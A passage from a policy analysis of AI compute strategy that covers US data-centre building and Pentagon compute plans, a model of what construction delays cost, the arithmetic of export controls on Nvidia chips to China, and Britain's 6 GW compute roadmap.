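There is no sign that the administration adopted the target. OpenAI kept making the case, adding in a later filing to the federal energy regulator that China had 34 nuclear reactors under construction and the United States had none. Some of Lehane's smaller requests matched existing policy. The week before his letter, the Department of Energy had recommended standard federal rules for connecting very large users to the grid.

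### What the Pentagon wants to own

Private construction doesn't by itself give the armed forces any computing power. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for what the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). He promised "substantial resources" for access to compute, partly drawn from the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies were investing, but he gave no figure. One heading in the strategy puts competition above centralized planning.

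In the strategy, military need is mainly a reason for speed. Hegseth calls military AI a race and wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its makers intend. The military also has reason to want its own computers, because classified work needs data centres that can withstand attack by another state.

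The department has since requested $29.5 billion in its 2027 budget for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers in hardened data centres cleared for secret work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a smaller request, which may overlap with this one. Lehane's letter gives a cost of over $400 billion for nearly seven gigawatts of Stargate sites, or about $57 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $29.5 billion would buy about half a gigawatt, and probably less after the department paid for the extra security. The $29.5 billion is about 4% of what the big technology companies are spending in 2026.

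Even that sum is uncertain. The Department of War requested money for the AI Arsenal as mandatory funding, outside the regular annual budget. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $350 billion in such requests, which depend on Congress passing a special budget bill. Novelly's *'A terrible risk'* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators doubted in June that there would be another such bill. Their own defence bill moves nearly $69 billion of the requested money into the regular budget, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. That would leave about $281 billion dependent on a special bill, possibly including the money for the AI Arsenal.

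Until the department has its own machines, it depends on companies. Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia plan "AI factories" with 100,000 GPUs for federal customers, alongside a deployment of two million, according to *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026). The Action Plan recommended agreements that would give the military priority access to private computing in a national emergency. In June, Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company could, without prior approval, disable or alter an AI system that troops depend on.

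Such orders show the limits of counting private chips as national strength. The department can change suppliers, and it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the American lead consists mostly of chips that paying customers are already using. In a crisis, the government would have to displace those customers under contracts or emergency powers it has never tried at this scale.

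### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the most detailed case for speed. They built a financial model of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre and placed it in ten countries, with the same revenue everywhere but different costs, taxes and building times. The owner rents out Nvidia GB200 chips at an initial $10 an hour, keeps them 70% busy and replaces them every four years. The model adds up twelve years of income after costs and taxes, plus a final value of eight times average yearly earnings, and discounts future amounts at about 6% a year. In the United States the total is roughly $10 billion.

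They then changed one assumption at a time to see how much value the American data centre would lose.

| Change | Loss of value, $ million |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| 20% tariff on servers, 60% passed on to buyers | 172 |
| Immediate tax write-off for equipment ends | 61 |

A company should therefore be willing to pay double for electricity if that gets its data centre running a year sooner. Most of a data centre's cost is chips and servers, which are priced much the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour matter little.

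The cost of delay follows almost directly from the discount rate. At a 6% discount rate, moving every cost and payment back a year reduces the project's value by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7%, which is very close to the model's result. A company with a higher discount rate would lose a larger share. The calculation leaves out the advantage a developer gains by training a better model before its competitors, which the paper discusses separately.

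Building times are less certain. For the United States, the researchers took 20 large projects with known start dates from Epoch AI's records. Projects with their own power plants took 13 months on average to begin operating, and those on the grid took 25. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because connection queues are growing and the records may over-represent unusually fast projects. The average of the two is 24 months, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. For India's grid, they relied mainly on two projects by a single company. They describe the results as subjective estimates, and the five months they added to the American figures exceeds the two-month gap between the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

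Small changes in these times reorder the ranking. The United States ranks second, behind the UAE. It would rank first if its projects finished nine months sooner, and fifth if they finished a year later.

The researchers' policy conclusions differ from Lehane's. They oppose spending public money on data centres, which they expect to be profitable anyway, and would rather shorten the queues for grid connections. They suggest that grid operators could charge for applications, because industry insiders told the researchers that two-thirds of data-centre power requests "vanish" when developers have to pay. Other states could also copy Texas, which lets power plants connect before every grid upgrade is finished and limits their output when lines are full. Texas connects projects in two to three years, while the rest of the country takes five to seven.

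Demand has a larger effect than delay. In the model, 5% more revenue raises the data centre's value by about 8.5%. If a 5% shortfall lowers the value by a similar amount, it would cost more than a year's delay, so a company that rushed to build and then found too few customers could do worse than one that waited. The researchers warn governments that the industry's success depends on demand, but the model can't predict whether that demand will exist.

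### How fragile the American lead is

The model explains why a company might prefer Texas to Germany, but its ten countries don't include China, so it can't be used to assess whether China is catching up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rely on other evidence for that. In 2025, the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters and China hosted 14%. But power and permits are getting harder to obtain in the United States, while China has enough electricity and land for every chip it could plausibly make.

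The same paper puts China's AI chip production in 2026 at only 1 to 2% of America's, so China seems unlikely to overtake the United States soon. The five American firms in Epoch AI's estimate already owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, well above China's target for 2030.

The lead could still shrink quickly. If every new American project slipped by a year, halting growth in the American stock, while China's kept growing at September's rate of 146%, a lead of 9 to 1 would fall below 4 to 1 in twelve months. Nobody expects a complete standstill, and China may not sustain that rate, but the example shows why supporters of outbuilding worry about delays. Their case is stronger as an argument for keeping a wide margin than as a warning that China is about to overtake the United States.

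The researchers also want a wide lead for safety reasons. They argue that a close race pressures democracies to cut corners, and that a clear lead would leave more time for oversight. They say they want democracies to gain ground relative to their rivals without speeding up the AI build-out as a whole. That is difficult to do by building alone, since most measures that help one country get ahead also add to the world's total compute.

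### Building with allies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues don't think the United States can build enough computing capacity alone. Power and public patience are limited, and many foreign customers will need computing nearby because of privacy laws or because their applications need fast responses. The Gulf states offer speed and money, but they also have close ties to China and are within reach of Iran, which struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026. The Gulf states together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

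The researchers therefore propose a loose coalition of democracies. Canada could contribute hydroelectric power; the Nordic countries, wind and a cool climate; Australia, sunshine; and Europe and Japan, capital. Members would speed up approval of each other's investments, secure critical minerals together and share research on AI safety. Spreading the data centres over several countries might also soften local opposition, because no community would have to host so many.

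The researchers estimate, however, that most of these allies build more slowly than the United States. A coalition would add sites and electricity, but it would do little to speed up construction unless its members first fixed their own queues. It would also put some capacity outside Washington's control. In a crisis, for example, the Finnish government would have the first say over an American-owned data centre in Finland.

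The researchers acknowledge that allies have their own doubts about relying on Washington. To make coalition membership worthwhile, they suggest giving members preferential access to advanced chips, perhaps through a negotiated version of the Biden administration's tiered export rule. The offer would have value only if those chips were harder to get outside the coalition.

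## The case for limiting the rival's chips

Building data centres faster raises American compute, but the ratio of American to Chinese compute also depends on how much China has. The US government has some control over that because American companies design most of the chips Chinese developers want. Supporters of export controls therefore plan around the ratio, and argue that protecting it by refusing to sell chips costs less than building more data centres.

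### The arithmetic of a ratio

Call the leader's capacity A, the rival's capacity B and the leader's exports to the rival x. If factories can make extra chips for the rival, the leader keeps everything it had:

ratio = A ÷ (B + x)

If supply is fixed, each chip the rival buys is one the leader goes without:

ratio = (A − x) ÷ (B + x)

Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing capacity and the rival has 10, a lead of 10 to 1. Exporting 5 units to the rival cuts the lead to 6.7 to 1 if the leader's own capacity stays at 100, and to 6.3 to 1 if the exports reduce it to 95. Most of the drop comes from the rival's gain, because 5 units are a twentieth of the leader's capacity but half of the rival's.

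Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing capacity and the rival has 10. If the leader keeps its 100 units and sells the rival 5 more, it would have to build another 50 to restore its 10-to-1 lead. At a lead of R to 1, offsetting each exported unit takes about R units of construction, which is why supporters consider it cheap to withhold chips. This comparison leaves out the seller's lost revenue and any response by the rival.

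A government that plans by ratio can still allow some chip exports. If factories can expand, a leader that accepts a compute advantage of R to 1 can export up to A ÷ R − B. In the example, a government that would accept 8 to 1 could allow 2.5 units of exports, and that allowance would shrink as the rival's own production grew.

In January 2026 the US government capped Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H200 at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* warns that the cap could still allow up to two million sales. If the same cap covered every American chip and Chinese companies bought all they could, the ratio of new American to new Chinese chips would fall to 2 to 1 or lower, whatever the starting lead. Before the rule existed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly argued that a few hundred thousand H200s matter much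 less than several million.

### Two models of what sales would do

In October 2025 the Trump administration was considering sales to China of the B30A, a planned Nvidia chip with half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. Chinese developers could have made up for the lower performance by buying twice as many. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that a training cluster built with B30As would have cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built with B300s.

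The institute modelled how the chips made in 2026 would be divided between the two countries. It assumed that America would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents and China 167,000, and that American buyers would get three-quarters of whatever China didn't take. It varied China's purchases and the factories' ability to make extra chips. The leads in the table are the institute's figures, and the quantities and shares follow from its assumptions.

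| American chips reaching China | Million B300-equivalents | US lead, factories can expand | US lead, supply fixed | China's share of new compute, supply fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31 | 31 | 2% |
| 4% of planned output, all smuggled | 0.28 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 6% |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 18% |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 45% of all US companies' planned output | 3.10 | 1.6 | 0.9 (China ahead) | 46% |

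The 26% was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls of 2022. The 45% assumes that Chinese companies would stockpile chips as they stockpiled chipmaking machines in 2024. (For the last row, the institute gives 31% of planned output where factories can expand, but only 45% reproduces its lead of 1.6.)

These ratios compare one year's new chips, so they start far above the estimates for installed stock. The 31 to 1 ratio is the least certain number in the table because it depends on Huawei's output, for which the institute averaged two very different estimates. The lower estimate would put the lead at about 56 to 1, and the higher one at about 22 to 1. If China buys 1.13 million B300-equivalents, the lead stays between 3.8 and 4.2 to 1 whichever estimate is used. The factories' ability to expand also makes only a modest difference. The lead depends almost entirely on how much China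 buys, which the institute had to assume.

After Trump decided against selling Blackwells, attention moved to the older H200. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) repeats the exercise with three changes. It assumes that the same Chinese spending buys only 70% as much computing, with state subsidies of up to $15 billion. It also assumes that smugglers still bring in some Blackwells. Finally, it calculates each result twice, once at 8-bit precision and once assuming that developers can make full use of Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks.

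With no exports or smuggling, the American lead in new chips was 21 to 1 at 8 bits and 49 to 1 at 4 bits. Unrestricted H200 sales reduced it to between 4.0 to 1 and 1.3 to 1 (1.2 in the report's summary) at 8 bits, and to between 6.7 to 1 and 2.1 to 1 at 4 bits. A planner who doesn't know which precision developers will use next year could therefore be wrong about the ratio by a factor of about two, even with a complete record of shipments.

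### What an exported chip costs at home

The formula for fixed supply fits 2026 better if chip production has replaced electricity as the tightest limit on American data center construction, as the Washington think tank CNAS argued that May in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). TSMC's chief executive had said demand for its advanced capacity was about three times supply, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. Renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, although chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age.

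CNAS concludes that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. Its best evidence comes from March 2026, when sales of the H200 had stalled and Nvidia moved manufacturing capacity at TSMC to its next generation, Vera Rubin, for which OpenAI and Google had confirmed orders.

If high-bandwidth memory limits chip production, the United States loses roughly 1.7 units of computing for each unit China gains from H200 exports, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). An H200 uses six stacks of this memory and a B200, a Blackwell chip, uses eight of the same kind, so making 100,000 H200s for China means making 75,000 fewer B200s. Each B200 does about 2.25 times the arithmetic of an H200. In the earlier example, exports of 5 would then reduce the leader's computing by 8.5, and the lead would fall to 6.1.

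But this argument applies only to newly made chips. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and quarterly sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 at the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress found only weak public evidence that selling this inventory to China would deprive American customers. Some customers might have wanted the chips at the $27,000 that Nvidia was reportedly asking in China, since online prices in the United States ran from $30,000 to $34,000. Still, CNAS's "one fewer" claim is too strong for unsold chips, so the objection to selling them rests on what they add to China's capacity.

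### Anthropic's two futures

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), also published in May, describes what a protected ratio might achieve. In its first scenario, the US government closes the gaps in its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the second, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, because they still get American chips and train on the outputs of American models. Anthropic cites a study's projection that the United States will have roughly 11 times the compute of China's AI sector if the government tightens its restrictions.

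Anthropic argues that a wide lead would let democracies set the rules for AI and make safety talks with China more productive. Like Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it also worries that a close race would weaken safety. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs scarce chips, so it would gain commercially from the policies it recommends. Its hardware figures come from other analysts and don't depend on its good faith. The estimate of 12 to 24 months is its own judgement and assumes that a hardware lead will produce a lead in models.

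### What China bought in 2026

Erich Grunewald, one of the researchers behind the smuggling estimate that Epoch AI cites, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. He gave a 90% chance that the total would fall between 150,000 and 600,000. He expected about 60% to be legally imported H200s and 25% to be domestically produced Huawei chips. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad through intermediaries.

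Very few chips were imported legally at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). American reluctance wasn't the main reason, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes Kessler pressing his staff to approve sales faster. China began to let some chips in during August, but James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that buyers, who were each allowed up to 100,000 chips, had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

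Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter and then stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips, or 23,000 B300-equivalents by the Institute for Progress's conversion. Grunewald's forecast implies about 192,000 B300-equivalents from legal imports, roughly eight times as many. If China's other sources of chips supplied as much as forecast, its total would be about 150,000 B300-equivalents, at the bottom of his range.

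China's official statistics, however, suggest faster growth than Grunewald forecast. The national total rose by about 1,000 exaflops, or one million H100-equivalents, in the first nine months of 2026. His forecast, corrected for the missing imports, gives only 380,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents for the whole year, depending on the precision used to convert. Huawei and its Chinese competitors may have produced more than he expected, or the gap may come from the same differences in counting that separate official and independent totals.

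The Institute for Progress also wrongly expected Chinese restrictions on American chips to be short-lived, because Chinese factories couldn't meet domestic demand. Given how small sales actually were, its B30A model would give the United States a lead of about 27 to 1 in new chips before counting smuggled ones, close to its result for a complete ban. In 2026 China's own import policy achieved much of what supporters of export controls wanted Washington to achieve.

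### Smuggled and rented chips

Even a small amount of smuggling can greatly reduce the lead when the rival makes few chips of its own. In the B30A model, smuggling 4% of American output cuts the lead from 31 to less than 12. The institute derived the 4% from a CNAS estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024, and assumed the same share for 2026.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimates the number in two ways, based on the fact that a smuggler must divert each chip from its lawful route and then find a buyer. The first estimate starts from allegations of diversion in 2024 and 2025 and adjusts for false claims and undetected cases. The second adds up what investigators have reported about vendors and the size of their deals. The two ranges overlap substantially, which is reassuring, but both start from detected cases. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group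 that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes, including direct acquisition by Chinese universities and research institutes.

Renting is simpler, because the chip never has to enter China. Grunewald left rented computing out of his forecast, but he noted an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for one Southeast Asian cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. The cluster could reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026, more than three-quarters of what he expected China to acquire in the whole year.

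ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the entire rental market at 9 million, after subtracting sales to China, chips whose owners don't rent them out and capacity reserved for leading American developers from a total of some 20 million. Counting all of that market as China's would give a much higher total, but Chinese companies would have to be its only customers.

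Until November 2026 such rental was largely lawful, because American export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend the law to remote access, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic published its paper in May.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known opponent of withholding chips. He said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In 2025 he persuaded Trump to drop a ban on less powerful chips. He argued that America was better off if China depended on US-designed chips than if China went without them (Phenomenal World, 2025).

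The argument for selling Nvidia chips to China is the reverse of China's case for guaranteed orders. Sales keep Chinese programmers writing for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, while a ban sends them and other customers to Huawei. Revenue from China also helps fund Nvidia's research on its next chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that the rollout of Chinese chips "seemingly accelerated" as American controls tightened, and that developers are adapting more models to run on them. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

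Supporters of controls doubt that selling chips creates lasting dependence. CNAS (2025) contrasts a chip with electricity, whose supplier can raise the price or cut off the customer at any time. Once a Chinese company owns a chip, it can run Chinese software on it and replace it later. Creating dependence also requires China to buy the chips, and the Institute for Progress says Beijing reserves part of its market for domestic ones whatever Washington does. China refused most H200 deliveries in 2026 because, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, the government would rather build demand for its own industry.

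The evidence on whether controls push China to replace foreign chips with its own is less clear. Chinese production grew as the controls tightened, but Beijing had launched its main chip programmes years earlier, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the controls contributed. The Institute for Progress accepts that a total ban could push expert developers such as DeepSeek to help fix Huawei's software, but argues that better software would achieve little while Huawei can't get enough chips made. Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2028 if Huawei relies on Chinese memory.

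This reply depends on keeping chipmaking equipment and memory out of China as well as finished chips. The institute wants to ban all exports to China of immersion lithography machines, which print the fine patterns on advanced chips and which China can't yet make commercially. Without such controls, refusing to sell chips could protect the ratio for a few years but worsen it later.

The loss of research money matters little while chips are scarce. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules on overseas data centres could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Colette Kress, the acting chief executive, said that the backlog of orders for newer chips would protect total revenue. If demand elsewhere weakened, the loss of Chinese customers would hurt Nvidia much more.

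### The rules in December 2026

American companies may still sell the H200 to China if they get a licence. Under a January 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, considers applications case by case for chips up to the performance of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Besides the 50% cap, sellers must certify that exports won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. The rule also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and applicants to list any remote users from China and seven other places (Federal Register, 2026). The government collects a 25% tariff as the chips pass through the country.

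This policy doesn't cover more powerful chips, including Blackwell and Vera Rubin. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance at the end of May that the licence requirement depends on where the parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rules by buying through a foreign subsidiary.

Under the rules of 16 November, an overseas data centre needs a licence to use advanced American chips if it supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying American-owned customers. BIS named these countries because it sees a risk that chips sent there will be diverted to China.

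The law firm says the rule took effect on 19 November. When the department announced the rule, Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay. The law firm's date is probably right for the rule as a whole, since the firm wrote after the rule's publication, though some provisions may start later.

Nvidia has decided to stop shipping Hopper chips, so the H200 licence now has little practical use, and the company's forecasts no longer include such sales. The rental rule is likely to affect the ratio more. BIS will have to rely on data-centre operators to report who their customers are, and the rule's effect will depend heavily on how much computing BIS treats as "significant".

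## The case for building to forecast need

Most countries can't use the strategies described so far. Britain, for example, can't outbuild the United States or China, and it has too little control over the supply of AI chips to hold a rival back. Governments in this position often start instead by asking how much computing their hospitals, businesses and researchers will use, and how much of it has to run inside the country.

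A country can lose access to computing abroad. The American rules of November 2026 were aimed at Chinese companies, but in a severe shortage even a friendly government might put its own users first. A country therefore needs enough capacity at home to keep essential services running if foreign computing becomes unavailable. This could be called its sovereign minimum. Above that minimum, it can choose between building and renting.

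Britain is a good test of this approach because it has published its evidence. In July 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented a ten-point plan to Parliament. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits up to £2 billion of public money by 2030 and forecasts that Britain will need at least 6 GW of AI-capable data centres by then. A separate evidence annex (DSIT, 2025) explains the model of demand and supply that DSIT commissioned from the consultancy McKinsey.

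### How McKinsey forecast demand

McKinsey measured demand for both AI and ordinary computing, such as databases and websites, in gigawatts (GW) of IT load. In its medium scenario, total demand rises from 1.8 GW in 2024 to 6.3 GW in 2030 and 9.6 GW in 2035. The low and high scenarios for 2035 are 7.4 and 13.6 GW. AI accounts for about a third of demand in 2024 and three-quarters in 2035.

DSIT treats one gigawatt as enough to power about a million high-end GPUs. This figure is higher than the 770,000 H100s per gigawatt given earlier because it leaves out the power used by the rest of the server and the network.

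To forecast business use, McKinsey estimated how much value AI could create in each industry and how quickly firms would adopt it. It converted the result into spending, then converted the spending into power using an operating cost per watt. For consumers, it multiplied the number of times a day a person would use a language model by the computing each use would take. For training, it started from the known costs of developers such as OpenAI and projected past growth forward. It estimated other AI work from forecasts of Nvidia's chip shipments. Most of the figures after 2030 are extrapolations from global trends.

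The result is a forecast of how much computing British customers would want to buy. That is reasonable for a planner to know, but it doesn't show which services Britain has to run at home.

### From the gap to the 6 GW target

The gap is forecast demand minus forecast supply. To estimate supply, McKinsey counted announced data centres, added Britain's likely share of investment by the five largest cloud companies, and allowed for delays in connecting sites to the grid. In its base case, supply reaches 3.3 GW in 2030, against demand of 5.1 to 8.5 GW. DSIT concludes that Britain could be short by up to 5 GW.

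Its summary introduces the 5 GW figure with the words "Even under optimistic conditions", but the figure is the highest demand minus the base-case supply. That base case appears to be McKinsey's low supply scenario, since growth at the same rate would bring it to about 5.5 GW in 2035, close to the low scenario's 5.4 GW. In the medium supply scenario, Britain fixes its grid-connection delays but still has expensive electricity and complex planning rules, and supply reaches 5.3 GW in 2030.

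| Demand in 2030 | Gap with base supply (3.3 GW) | Gap with medium supply (5.3 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Low, 5.1 GW | 1.8 GW | none (0.2 GW spare) |
| Medium, 6.3 GW | 3.0 GW | 1.0 GW |
| High, 8.5 GW | 5.2 GW | 3.2 GW |

McKinsey itself expected base supply and medium demand, which would leave a gap of 3 GW, including 2.7 GW for AI. This forecast appears only in the method annex. Anyone who reads just the summary would see a figure more than 50% higher.

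DSIT doesn't show how it arrived at the 6 GW target. The arithmetic works best if the target covers all data centres, because the base supply of 3.3 GW plus the AI gap of 2.7 GW is exactly 6 GW. The target is also close to the medium forecast of total demand. But DSIT describes the 6 GW as "AI-capable", and in the same sentence calls it three times Britain's current data-centre capacity, which includes ordinary data centres.

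Britain had about 1.8 GW of data centres in 2025, of which 0.5 GW was for AI, according to McKinsey's medium supply scenario. A target of 6 GW in total means adding about 4.2 GW, while 6 GW for AI alone means adding 5.5 GW. If ordinary computing grows by 6% a year, as McKinsey expects, the medium forecast for AI demand in 2030 would be about 4.6 GW, and a target of 6 GW for AI alone would exceed it by almost a third.

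### The public share: 420 exaflops

Most of this capacity would be private. The state's share is mainly the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives researchers and smaller companies access to two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. DSIT wants to expand the AIRR from 21 "AI exaflops" in 2025 to 420 in 2030, at a cost of over £1 billion.

The justification is a forecast that the public sector will need up to 0.2 GW by 2030, mostly to run AI in healthcare. DSIT equates this with an additional 420 exaflops and describes it as a rise of up to 22 times since 2024. But in its medium scenario, public demand only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 GW. A 22-fold rise to 0.2 GW would have to start from about 0.009 GW, which is close to DSIT's figure for the power of the two existing supercomputers. DSIT therefore seems to have compared future demand with present public supply.

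The target also seems to have come before the evidence. *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, dates the twentyfold commitment to January 2025, six months before the annex. Twenty times 21 is 420, so the forecast of need matches a multiple ministers had already announced.

The AIRR's purpose also differs from what hospitals need. It mainly supports research, experiments, start-ups and two government AI bodies, while hospitals that use AI every day need a reliable service. DSIT has better evidence of need among researchers. Applications for one public GPU cluster exceeded its capacity by 350%, and the developers of RETFound, a model that detects eye disease, had to shrink their images because they lacked enough computing power. But they trained it on 8 to 16 Nvidia A100s, a tiny fraction of the number of chips in Isambard-AI. Their difficulty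 is a good argument for easier access to public machines, but it only weakly supports building twenty times as many.

DSIT doesn't state the numerical precision at which it measures AI exaflops. Isambard-AI's 5,448 Nvidia chips are rated at about 21 AI exaflops in total, or 3.9 petaflops each. That is close to an H100's sparse 8-bit rating and four times its ordinary 16-bit rating. By China's method of counting, the goal of 420 AI exaflops would be about 105 exaflops, roughly 1% of China's national target. Leaving the precision unstated also makes the goal easier to meet, since new chips will have much higher ratings at 4 bits.

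That could affect the budget, because at the rating used for Isambard-AI, spending £1 billion on about 400 more AI exaflops allows about £10,000 per H100 equivalent, while DSIT says a single H100 costs up to £36,000. DSIT can afford the target only if newer chips are far cheaper for the same performance, or if it counts their performance at a lower precision.

### How much of the forecast is need

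DSIT calls McKinsey's work preliminary and says it isn't an agreed government forecast. DSIT is less cautious in the roadmap, where it says "we forecast" that Britain will need the 6 GW.

The most important omission is an estimate of the sovereign minimum in 2030. DSIT gives good reasons for keeping some work in Britain, because health and defence data are sensitive and some applications, such as self-driving vehicles, need faster responses than a distant server can provide. But it accepts that training can usually run abroad, as can some of the work Britain's data centres already do. It concludes that current supply meets sovereign demand, but the only part of future demand it clearly treats as essential is the public sector's 0.2 GW, about 3% of the medium forecast. Banks, energy companies and others would add to this, but nobody has published a figure for them.

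The forecast could also be too low because it leaves out any significant growth in the training of frontier models (the most advanced ones) in Britain. DSIT wants at least one of its AI Growth Zones, where developers get faster grid connections and cheaper power, to exceed 1 GW by 2030. Using a site of that size to train frontier models would add a third to the expected gap.

Costs make this unlikely. DSIT estimates that a data centre costs £9.50 per watt to operate in London and £8.40 in Virginia. It then puts the cost of training GPT-4 in Britain at about £9.5 billion, the cost of running a full gigawatt for a year. But elsewhere in the annex, it gives GPT-4's training power as 10 to 100 megawatts, so the real cost would be at most a tenth of DSIT's estimate. The mistake doesn't affect the comparison between countries.

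Assumptions about efficiency and adoption matter more than any of this. If each AI task took a third less computing than McKinsey expects and people didn't use AI more in response, medium demand in 2030 would fall by about 1.5 GW, half the expected gap. But DSIT points out that people probably would use it more, so even the direction of the error is hard to predict. DSIT also warns that regulation, poor returns or supply problems could keep generative AI from spreading as expected. In July 2025, only 21% of British businesses used any AI.

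### Rivals in a forecast of need

A target based on need shouldn't depend on what other countries are building, but DSIT cites their plans as a reason to act. It mentions France's €109 billion for AI infrastructure and India's $1.3 billion, and warns of "falling behind global competitors". The roadmap's section "A global race" cites public investment in the United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. DSIT also notes that other countries are building AI campuses of more than 1 GW, the same size it wants for Britain's largest zone.

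McKinsey's model does not use any of these plans directly. But the forecasts it does use, of Nvidia's shipments and global trends, reflect what the rest of the world is expected to build, so a worldwide boom would raise its estimate of British need.

The target is also close to what Britain would need just to keep its 2024 share of world data-centre capacity. DSIT expects that share to fall from 3% in 2024 to 1.5% in 2030 if British supply reaches only 3.3 GW. That implies a world total of about 220 GW, 3% of which is 6.6 GW. A planner who ignored need and tried only to preserve Britain's share would therefore have chosen almost the same target. DSIT doesn't say that it did this, but its evidence doesn't rule it out.

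By October 2026 the government had moved further away from justifying the 6 GW figure by need alone, though the figure hadn't changed in fifteen months. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) says Britain requires 6 GW to protect its national interest, remain "in the conversation internationally" and have secure access to AI models.

A target based on forecast need can reasonably take other countries' plans into account. If foreign companies buy most of the world's chips, renting compute abroad becomes expensive or impossible, and Britain has to meet more of its demand at home. HM Treasury makes this argument, saying that domestic capacity would give the country more options if global supply tightened. To justify a particular number this way, however, the Treasury would have to estimate how likely such a shortage is and which services would suffer.

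Domestic capacity is only partial insurance. DSIT defines sovereignty as the ability to act independently "where it matters most", and wants capacity that is physically in Britain. But American companies would own much of it, and both public supercomputers run on American chips. Britain could keep existing machines running through a dispute, but it couldn't replace them.

### The Tony Blair Institute's alternative

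The most detailed outside criticism came in the same month as the roadmap. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) accepts that Britain needs more computing, but argues that it shouldn't try to outbuild the United States or China or compete to train frontier models. The institute, a London think tank, thinks Britain would gain more from using AI widely in health, education, government and industry.

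The paper compares three strategies. Britain could leave construction to the market and risk depending on other countries. It could spend more than £40 billion to build 15 to 30 GW in five years, enough to train frontier models. The institute prefers a middle course of building 3 to 5 GW within a decade, across around ten new AI data centres in different regions. It expects this to need little public money, because private companies would invest if the government reformed planning and electricity.

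The institute doesn't derive its 3 to 5 GW from need either. It points out that 5 GW in 2030 would keep Britain at around 3% of world capacity, based on forecasts of 122 GW from Goldman Sachs and just over 150 GW from McKinsey. DSIT's figures imply a much higher world total of 220 GW. A 3% share could therefore mean anything from 3.7 to 6.6 GW, which makes it a poor basis for a precise target.

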